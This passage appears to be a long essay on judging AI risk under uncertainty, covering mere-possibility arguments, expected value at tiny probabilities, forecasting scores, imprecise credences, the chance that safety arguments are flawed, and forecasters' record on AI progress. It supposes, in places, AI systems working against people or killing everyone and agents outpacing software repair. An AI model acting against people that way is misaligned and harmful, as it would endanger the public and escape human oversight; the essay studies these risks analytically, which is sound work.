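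The claim that a future AI may act by means nobody can imagine is harder to judge. Nobody can refute it, and nobody can make it more specific, since describing the means would require imagining them. An AI might also help people by means nobody can imagine, so the claim appears to fail the test of alternative effects. Releasing an AI, like releasing the earthworm, may involve more uncertainty than not releasing it, but more uncertainty does not always mean more danger. The worm's unforeseen effects would probably be harmful because the soil already works, and an arbitrary change to a working system is likely to make it worse. With AI, one would need some reason to think that the AI would be working against people. Without such a reason, the claim shows only that much is unknown, but someone who has one can use the claim to answer the objection that a danger isn't real unless somebody can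 say how it would happen.

The claim does involve great novelty and perhaps unlimited spread, so it supports cheap safeguards that work against many causes of harm. Hansson gave the example of a factory where fire is so improbable that sprinklers look uneconomical. Installing them may still be wise, because a fire could start in a way the calculations left out. Similarly, a laboratory's directors could more easily defend training an AI model that caused an unforeseen accident if they had isolated it during testing and kept the ability to shut it down. The claim is a reason to take these precautions, but not, on its own, a reason to abandon the model.

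The claim that "more capable agents may find software flaws faster than people repair them" holds up best. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Defenders might instead use the same agents to find and repair the flaws first. But researchers can measure how fast flaws are found and repaired, so evidence can replace the mere possibility, as with smoking. Suppose agents find 1,000 serious flaws a month in widely used programs, and programmers repair 600. The number of unrepaired flaws then grows by 400 a month. If agents also help with repairs, and 1,200 flaws are repaired each month, the backlog shrinks.

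People find software flaws without AI, but not as fast as such an agent could, so the claim passes the test of alternative causes. The harm could spread widely because many organisations use the same programs, though people can usually repair the damage. After a wave of break-ins, a laboratory would struggle to defend having released the agent to everyone at once when it could have given programmers a few weeks' head start. The claim deserves weight now, and how much depends on the measurements.

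### Where the procedure struggles

Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, called symmetry arguments weak and preliminary, because more elaborate reasoning will make them obsolete. He suggested treating them as rules of thumb that help people build better arguments. The AI examples support his view, since the main difficulty is deciding whether one effect is as plausible or as urgent as another, and the tests include no method for doing so.

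The test of alternative causes also fails when several companies could each cause the same harm. A company can say that if it does not release a flaw-finding agent, a rival will, so the break-ins are just as plausible either way. Every rival can say the same, so the test would excuse them all. To avoid this, A has to stand for what the companies do together. This version of the test suits a government, which can regulate all the companies, better than it suits a single company.

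Irreversible outcomes cause a different problem. The tests do allow for the size of an outcome, so a somewhat earlier cure for one disease, being less urgent, cannot cancel out a risk of human extinction. But suppose that AI might kill everyone and might equally plausibly prevent a pandemic that would have killed everyone. Under the test of alternative effects, these possibilities cancel out, but this leaves out the option of waiting. If the pandemic is equally likely to strike in any of the next hundred years, a five-year delay gives up about a twentieth of the protection. The delay is therefore worthwhile if developers can use it to reduce the danger from AI by more than a twentieth, but not if they would learn nothing in that time.

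Delays can also be hard to end. In the early 1980s, countries around the world imposed lifetime bans on blood donation by men who have sex with men, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Hansson noted that many kept the ban after better blood tests had made it unnecessary. A government that plans a five-year pause in AI development should not assume that the pause will end on schedule.

The criteria of novelty and unlimited spread favour the alarmed side if people apply them only to dangers. Hansson originally proposed them for deciding when to take unknown dangers seriously, but he later recommended them for judging mere possibility arguments in general. Benefits can meet them too, since a cure for ageing could be as new as a plague and spread as far. The criteria can also be reassuring. Physicists sometimes feared that a more powerful particle accelerator might create a form of matter that would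 absorb the whole Earth. They dismissed the fear because particles from space with at least as much energy already hit the planet constantly. Similarly, an AI model that only does what others already do at a lower cost is less novel than one with unprecedented abilities.

Hansson's criterion about complex systems does favour caution, for the reason given about the soil. He suggested it might also apply to economies, as an argument for gradual rather than drastic reforms.

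### Small probabilities of enormous stakes

Hansson's procedure makes little use of probabilities. Other philosophers rely on expected value, which lets an unlikely outcome dominate a decision if it matters enough. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), Richard Yetter Chappell argued that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high.

One of his targets was David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises longtermism, roughly the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. Thorstad had argued that preventing extinction is unlikely to have overwhelming value unless the "time of perils" hypothesis is true, meaning that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall very low and stay there. For example, if the risk is 20% in every century, humanity will survive four more centuries on average (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Removing this century's risk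 raises the average to five, a gain of one century. But if the risk falls to 0.002% after this century, the average is 40,000 centuries (0.8 ÷ 0.00002), and removing this century's risk raises it to 50,000, a gain of 10,000.

Thorstad concluded that the time of perils hypothesis was probably false. Chappell replied that this was not enough. Someone who gives the hypothesis a probability of 1%, and a constant 20% risk the other 99%, should expect a gain of 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 101 centuries. The unlikely hypothesis accounts for 100 of them. A critic would have to show that the hypothesis is vanishingly improbable, or that equally high stakes on the other side cancel it out. Chappell also cited a 2010 point by Ord and colleagues that when an argument concludes that a disaster has only a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is flawed may be far larger than that probability.

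Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objected to defending an implausible claim by asking for a modest probability instead of giving evidence. The time of perils hypothesis requires the risk to be startlingly high today, fall to a ten-thousandth of that level or less within a few centuries, and stay there for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad saw no obvious reason to give this combination a probability anywhere near 1%. If the probability is one in a million, the expected gain in the example is about 1.01 centuries, hardly more than if the hypothesis were certainly false.

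Thorstad compared the dispute to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs whatever they give up by believing. According to the many-gods objection, one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers forever, or who punishes only believers not named Carol. This is the same problem of unlimited possibilities, with probabilities and payoffs added. Thorstad also imagined a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and has to listen to endless Christmas carols. He thought the right response was to argue that this is absurdly unlikely, without inventing an equally large benefit to balance it.

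Chappell replied in the comments on Thorstad's post that he had already allowed for high stakes that cancel out, and that the time of carols was not remotely as credible as the time of perils. He said he had used 1% to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who considered the probability negligible. He accused Thorstad of writing as if the hypothesis could be ruled out because the arguments for it were "inconclusive".

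Chappell's arithmetic is right, and showing that a catastrophe is unlikely is not enough to show that people can ignore it. But the arithmetic doesn't determine which possibilities deserve a 1% credence. Chappell assigns a vanishingly low credence to "Pascalian muggers", strangers who promise astronomical rewards in return for a wallet, so he needs a reason to treat the time of perils differently. One is that people want to survive and will work to reduce the risk, while nobody is working towards compulsory carols. That makes some fall in risk more likely, but it hardly shows that the risk will stay ten thousand times lower for a million years.

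The choice of probability matters just as much if one counts only people alive today. With eight billion people, a 1% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, while a one-in-ten-billion chance amounts to less than one. Evidence about how training can go wrong, such as Irving's, is a reason to think that 1% is closer to the truth than one in ten billion.

Thorstad also warned against making the same move repeatedly. Suppose an action would do ten billion times as much good as the alternatives, but only if five independent claims are all true. If each claim has a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is one in ten billion, and the action's expected advantage disappears.

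Some writers would ignore any probability below a certain threshold. Thorstad reported that the Marquis de Condorcet set the threshold at about one in 100,000, Borel at one in a million, and Bradley Monton at one in two million billion. The longtermists Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill replied that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet for a 35-mile cycle ride, which carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. They suggested that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. That minimum is ten times Borel's threshold and about equal to Condorcet's.

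Whether a probability falls below a threshold depends on how finely one divides the actions or outcomes. If the chance of success is proportional to the money, a single donation of $1,000 has a one-in-100-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, so under Borel's rule each donor should ignore it. Yet a million such donations together would have a chance well above his threshold. Someone could likewise divide a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe into 10,000 equally likely scenarios, each with a probability of one in ten million, and then ignore every one of them.

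### From "if" to "then"

People can also forget that a possibility is only a possibility. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accused writers on the ethics of new technology of starting with an improbable "if" and ending with a "then" that treats it as inevitable. One of his examples was research on ageing. If doctors could make people immortal, it would be fair to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. When writers drop the "if", the argument becomes that anyone who doubts the research will succeed is already complicit in murder.

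Nordmann contrasted this with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if current warming continues. That "if" leads people to ask whether the trend will continue and whether they can stop it, two questions they can investigate now. He thought skipping such questions was wasteful as well as illogical, because people have a limited amount of ethical concern and remote futures distract them from technologies already changing their lives.

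Remote dangers can still be worth examining. In a passage that Hansson quotes, Roache argued in 2008 that some highly unlikely events would be so bad that it is best to prepare for them. Her example was the possibility that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator then under construction, would destroy the Earth. Physicists were able to dispel that fear only because some of them took it seriously enough to check. Nordmann's complaint is stronger against people who write rules for a technology before anyone has shown that it is possible.

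One of his examples was that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, then lawmakers must change criminal codes to hold machines responsible. The condition was remote in 2007, but it has at least partly come true, since AI agents now write software and carry out other long tasks with little supervision. The conclusion still needs a separate argument, because lawmakers could hold the companies responsible instead.

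## Probabilities for events without precedent

A 1% chance that AI kills everyone would justify far more expense than a one-in-a-million chance. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth. They argued that a forecaster can justify a number to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past cases, deriving it from a theory, or citing a good record of earlier forecasts, and that none of these works for extinction caused by AI. They did not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability.

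### Past cases and theories

Car insurers rely on past accidents, and two sets of records might give estimates about 20% apart, which is accurate enough to price a policy. Political forecasters have a harder job. By 2015 no country had left the euro, but someone estimating whether Greece would leave could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. They accepted that AI differs from the insurance and political cases only in degree.

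A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can use them to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Forecasters have tried something similar for AI by assuming that a machine as capable as a person needs about as many computations as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't help them predict whether people would keep control of the machine.

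Even a large dataset may not include events as extreme as the one being estimated. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks in which deaths per attack follow a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a three-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the death tolls of the recorded attacks span only about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the extension covers another seven. If the curve bends down slightly beyond the recorded range, the estimate could be a thousand times too high.

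Without cases or a theory, forecasters fall back on judgement. Estimates made this way differed by a factor of at least 100 between some participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a months-long forecasting exercise. They also depend on how researchers ask the question. In a 2023 survey described by titotal, the median college graduate gave a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Researchers then showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. Most of these people probably had no settled estimate before they were asked. Evidence such as Irving's can still favour a higher estimate over a lower one.

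### Two forecasters and two scores

A forecaster with no theory might still ask people to trust her because she has been right before. Researchers use scoring rules to judge such a record. One such rule, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. If she says there is an 80% chance of rain and it rains, she scores ln 0.8, or −0.22. If it stays dry, she scores ln 0.2, or −1.61.

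The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The same 80% forecast of rain scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Both rules are strictly proper, meaning a forecaster can expect her best score only by reporting the probability she believes.

Narayanan and Kapoor used a thought experiment to argue that one cannot tell from forecasters' scores who exaggerates rare risks. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The two answer different sets of questions, and in each set the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F is the better forecaster, but each would have to make about a hundred million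 forecasts for one to be 95% sure that F would outscore G on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

The numbers are so large because G's habit affects only one question in a hundred, and only slightly. Averaged over all questions, F's expected advantage is about 0.01²/4, or 0.000025, on the logarithmic score and about 0.01³/3, or 0.00000033, on the Brier score. Luck has a much larger effect on each question. Either score has a variance of about 0.1 per question, so the average over *N* questions typically differs from its expected value by √(0.1/*N*). That difference shrinks to the size of F's advantage when *N* is about 0.1/0.000025², or 160 million, for the logarithmic score, and about 900 billion for the Brier score.

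Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that a systematic tendency to overestimate rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". Their arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on their setup, in which forecasters F and G answer different questions, so one may score better by luck. If F and G answered the same questions, their identical forecasts would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough to detect the difference with either score. About 99,000 of those would not help, because they would be about events with a probability above 1%, where F and G always agree. A researcher who could pick out the rare events would need only about 1,000 questions.

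A simpler test needs no second forecaster. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to each of 500 independent rare events. If she is right, about five should happen, and the chance that none does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If none happens, she has almost certainly been overestimating. If the true probability of each event is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. A few hundred well-chosen questions are therefore enough to detect this kind of overestimation.

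The events have to be independent. Five hundred questions about whether particular banks will fail this year are closer to one question about whether there will be a financial crisis. The test is also much better at exposing wrong estimates of 1% than wrong estimates of one in a million. If the true probability of each event is one in 10,000, someone who says one in a million is wrong by a factor of 100, but there is a 95% chance that none of the 500 events will happen and her record will look perfect.

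Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates. If an event happens, a forecaster who said one in a million scores −13.8, while one who said 1% scores −4.6. If it doesn't happen, saying 1% lowers the score by only 0.01. They argued that an unsure forecaster will therefore choose the top of her range, though they acknowledged that, more exactly, a proper score rewards her for reporting the mean of the probabilities she considers plausible. If she finds 10%, 0.1% and 0.001% equally plausible, the mean is 3.4%, although the middle figure is 0.1%. She should also use 3.4% to calculate an expected value, so reporting it is hardly a distortion.

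### Does forecasting skill carry over to AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a good record of predicting elections would be no reason to believe a forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. They thought the same was true of forecasts of extinction by AI, which is unlike anything that forecasters have had a chance to get right. The 500 rare events raise the same problem. They might include coups, earthquakes and dam failures, whose frequencies a forecaster can look up. Doing well on them shows that she uses those frequencies sensibly, but no such frequency exists for extinction by AI.

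Bad habits in estimating the probability of other rare events may carry over to AI, even if skill does not. titotal imagined asking a friend whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes and feels it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Someone who reasons this way about volcanoes will probably reason this way about AI. His record on rare events would reveal the habit and give people grounds to discount his estimate for AI. If his record were good, they would have one less reason to distrust him, but they would still need to hear his reasons.

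### Why use numbers at all?

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defended probabilities against this attack. She argued that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer words that readers interpret differently. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) noted that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves believed restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and asked how much they would increase it. The question is fair because their claim is also a forecast about an event without precedent.

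Numbers also make it easier to see opinions change. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example supports the use of forecasting, but it is weak evidence that forecasts of extinction are reliable, because wars have many precedents and the answer was known within weeks.

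Hickman gave another example in which one person puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if a cyberattack carried out with AI shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and would then raise her estimate of extinction to one in 1,000. The second gives it an 80% chance, so would go up only to 10.2%. By comparing these figures, each can see which events would surprise the other.

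The first person's figures are inconsistent, however. A 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction once it has happened together imply at least a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction, which is ten times her estimate for all causes involving AI. She has to raise that estimate or lower the one she would give after an attack. Hickman probably did not intend the inconsistency, but it supports her case, because nobody could have found it if the person had said that extinction was "very unlikely" and that the attack would make her "much more worried".

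Stating probabilities can expose muddled thinking, but probabilities that are consistent with each other may still have little evidence behind them. A government deciding whether to restrict AI needs the reasons for a forecast as well as the forecast, regardless of what it owes the people it restricts.

### One number or a range

Some philosophers think that when evidence is this thin, a single number is the wrong way to describe a reasonable person's belief. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrated their view with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems arbitrary to say that the chance of the next object being toothpaste is 54% rather than 18%. James Joyce and others hold that a reasonable person should instead have an imprecise credence, such as a range from 10% to 80%.

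The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes one way to picture an imprecise credence, as a committee inside one person's head. Every member has a precise credence that is compatible with the evidence. The person believes whatever the members agree on and has no settled opinion where they disagree. This distinguishes someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times and found it fair from someone who knows nothing about the coin, though both might say 50% if they had to give a single number.

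Elga agreed that ranges were initially plausible but argued that they give people no sensible way to act. His example is a pair of bets on a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Someone who takes both is sure to gain $5, so refusing both is a mistake, however likely she thinks rain is.

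A person with a precise credence will never make this mistake if she cares only about the money. Bet A has a positive expected value if her credence in rain is below 60%, and Bet B has one if it is above 40%, so she always has reason to accept at least one of them. But if her credence is a range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of Bet A runs from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50, and that of Bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. She seems free to refuse A and then B, which would leave her without the certain $5. She could bet as if her credence were the midpoint, 45%, but then she would bet exactly as someone with a precise credence of 45% would.

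Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that his argument does not apply if she always chooses the option whose worst expected value is highest, and knows that she will do so for both bets. She then foresees that if she refuses A, she will refuse B as well and get nothing, while if she accepts A, she will accept B to guarantee the $5. So she accepts both. But Elga noted that this rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, responded that Elga's assumptions about rationality were too strong, and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions without satisfying them.

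Whether a laboratory uses a single probability or a range can change what it does. Suppose it can spend $100 million on a delay that would prevent an accident costing $10 billion. If its credence that the accident would otherwise happen is 3%, the delay has an expected benefit of $300 million and is worth the money. If its credence is a range from 0.1% to 10%, the expected benefit is between $10 million and $1 billion. On a permissive rule, the laboratory may reasonably choose either way. On the rule that Elga conceded, it should delay, because otherwise its expected loss could be as high as $1 billion.

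Under this second rule, the decision depends heavily on the top of the range, and the laboratory may have no better grounds for choosing 10% as the top than for choosing 3% as a single estimate. Someone who wanted the delay could get it by arguing that 10% cannot be ruled out, which is much easier than showing that 10% is likely.

Making the range as wide as possible doesn't help either, because evidence then can't change it. If a safety test gives a result that is nine times as likely when a model is dangerous as when it is safe, a person whose credence in danger ran from 1% to 50% should now have a range from about 8% to 90%. But a range from 0% to 100% would stay the same, because for every credence in it, there is some starting credence that the evidence would raise or lower to that value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. It is awkward for anyone who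 literally means that nothing can be known about AI's future, since no test result, alarming or reassuring, would then make any difference.

Ranges are also harder to score. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a theorem that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. A range may describe a forecaster's evidence more honestly, but researchers cannot reward that honesty as they can with a single number. For public forecasts, it is probably most practical to publish a single number for scoring and say how much evidence supports it.

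### Reporting a model or allowing for error

Two people can also disagree about a number because they mean different things by it. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Ngo (2023) distinguished two ways of reporting probabilities. Some people report their inside view, the probability their own model of the world gives. Others follow what Ngo called Knightian norms, after Frank Knight, and first adjust that probability for flaws and gaps in the model that they cannot identify. Under these norms, a person who cannot imagine humans ever cooperating with aliens might still put the chance at 10% or 30%, because so much of their understanding of the question may be wrong.

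In Ngo's imagined conversation, one person says her credence in an AI catastrophe is 90%, because she sees almost no plausible way for people to survive. The other replies that nobody can predict the future well enough to be so sure. Both get frustrated, and they never discuss why she sees so few ways to survive. She is describing her model, while he thinks she is claiming her model has at most a 10% chance of being badly wrong. Ngo recommends saying "90% on my inside view" or leaving out the number and describing the model.

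He also suggested how to judge an error that one cannot identify. A person can consider how long she has studied the subject and how many of her earlier predictions came true, since the content of the model doesn't help. Ngo thought that adjusting for such errors often made little difference to what people should do. That seems too optimistic for expensive decisions, since a measure that is worth its cost at a probability of 90% may not be at 20%.

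### The chance that an argument is flawed

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) formalizes this kind of adjustment for scientific reports that give a catastrophe a tiny probability. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report gives P(X|A), the probability of X *if* the argument is sound, but people want to know P(X).

Since the argument is either sound or not, the catastrophe can happen in two ways, and their probabilities add up: P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A). The probability that two things are both true is the probability of the second multiplied by the probability of the first given the second. Hence:

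P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument has only a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is only one in 1,000. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is just under one in a billion. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

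A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers never need retracting, so the rate of errors is higher. A flaw can lie in the theory, in the model built from it or in the calculations. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

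Particle colliders were the paper's main case. An influential analysis of the RHIC, a collider in New York State, used reassuring evidence from natural particle collisions to put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

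The analysis had a flaw. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier estimate. The episode shows that experts can miss a serious gap in a safety argument, and that such a gap does not necessarily mean the activity is dangerous.

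Physicists made a better argument for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, where the main fear was that collisions would create black holes. Theory implies that any black holes would evaporate at once. If that is wrong, other physics suggests that they would behave in ways that make the natural evidence reassuring. If that is wrong too, either the black holes would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails, so the combined argument is much more reliable than a single chain of reasoning.

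Ord and colleagues still thought the case incomplete. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 would require a total risk below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw was only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for such a low figure. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the safety study, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. If his reasoning had a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the resulting risk would be 10⁻¹², or 10²⁸ times as large as 10⁻⁴⁰.

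The weak point in all these calculations is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument fails. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or how large the risk would be in that case, so anyone who makes the adjustment is guessing. This is true, but ignoring the second term in effect sets it to zero, which is also a guess and usually a worse one.

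To claim that a substantial danger remains when a safety argument fails, one needs some positive reason to expect harm. Otherwise the formula could seem to forbid every action, even dropping a pencil, since no argument proves beyond doubt that this will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, a reply similar to Hansson's test of alternative causes.

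### Confident predictions of doom

The formula applies equally to alarming arguments. Someone might argue in ten steps that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and put the chance at 99% if every step is right. If each step has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5% if the argument fails. The total chance of extinction is then 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 61%. That is still alarming, but the chance of survival is about 39% rather than 1%.

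Adjusting for the same chance of a flaw changes a reassuring estimate more. If an argument puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, again with a 40% chance of being flawed and a 5% chance of extinction if it is, the total is about 2%, or 20,000 times the original figure. In the collider case the chance of a flaw was small, so the adjustment mattered only for very extreme estimates. Arguments about AI are much less reliable than arguments in physics, so the adjustment can matter for moderate estimates too.

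The possibility that an argument is unsound limits how confident anyone can be in its conclusion. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 99%, but would put it at 5% if her argument failed, must be nearly 99% sure that the argument is sound. Few arguments about unprecedented technology deserve that much trust, whether they conclude that extinction is likely or that the danger is negligible.

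However, doubting an argument for doom does not always lower the estimate by much. In the comments on Ngo's essay, one reader said that being unable to predict when and how AI will develop made him *more* pessimistic, because it is hard to make a system safe without knowing what it will do. If he thinks the chance of extinction is 70% even when the ten-step argument fails, his total is about 87%. Because the 70% assumes that argument has failed, it must rest on a second one, that powerful systems are dangerous unless people understand them well, which he needs to defend separately.

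## How well AI capabilities have been forecast

People can check the claim that nobody can know what future AI systems will be able to do, because forecasters have been attaching dates and probabilities to AI progress for years, and many of those dates have passed. The forecasters were often badly wrong, sometimes expecting too little progress and sometimes far too much. How wrong they were depends a good deal on what they were predicting.

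### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who disagreed widely about extinction, also forecast events only a few years away. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for four months in 2022. Some were specialists in the risks discussed, and the rest were superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events. They went through four stages of discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

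Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, published on Astral Codex Ten, recounts that AI experts and superforecasters disagreed even though the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill should have made their forecasts converge. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Nobody can score those two figures yet. But 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, and the results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The participants had made their last changes by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This is how likely they thought four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

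| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecaster who gives an event a 9% chance is not necessarily wrong if it happens, but four such results are harder to excuse. If the four had been independent, the chance of all of them happening would have been about three in 100,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and one in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so it is more accurate to say that each group made one large mistake about AI than four separate ones.

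Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. Their greater accuracy there may therefore owe as much to enthusiasm for their field as to insight.

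Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. For most practical purposes, it is false that nobody can know the answers to questions like these.

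The near-term forecasting record doesn't favour either the AI experts' 3% probability of extinction or the superforecasters' 0.38%. The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the progress that occurred, but the Forecasting Research Institute found little relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

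The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of when AI will reach human-level general ability and how it will perform in the near future on a measure called the time horizon. For the first time, the institute also repeated a question from its first survey, in the summer of 2025, so it can now track changes in expert opinion. The time horizon question will have an answer much sooner than most of the tournament's questions did, which should give these forecasters a longer track record on AI itself.

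### From 5% to 98% in fourteen months

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. The tournament's participants could not have forecast this score in 2022 because the test did not exist yet. Their closest question was about the Mathematical Olympiad, an easier test, and almost all of them thought an AI gold medal by 2025 was unlikely.

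Test scores are hard to forecast partly because they usually follow an S-shaped curve. Nearly every problem is too hard for the models at first, and nearly every problem is easy by the end. If the odds that a model solves a typical Tier 4 problem grew by the same proportion every month, they had to grow by about 61% a month for the score to rise from 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months. Someone who expected growth of 27% a month would have predicted a score of about 60% for September 2026, and someone who expected 13% would have predicted about 23%, even though all three rates mean that the models were improving quickly.

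Some forecasting questions have no past scores to extrapolate from. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Mathematicians had worked on some of them for more than a century, so a forecaster could reasonably have thought a solution was decades away. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, by November 2026, about fourteen months after the survey.

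### Time horizons

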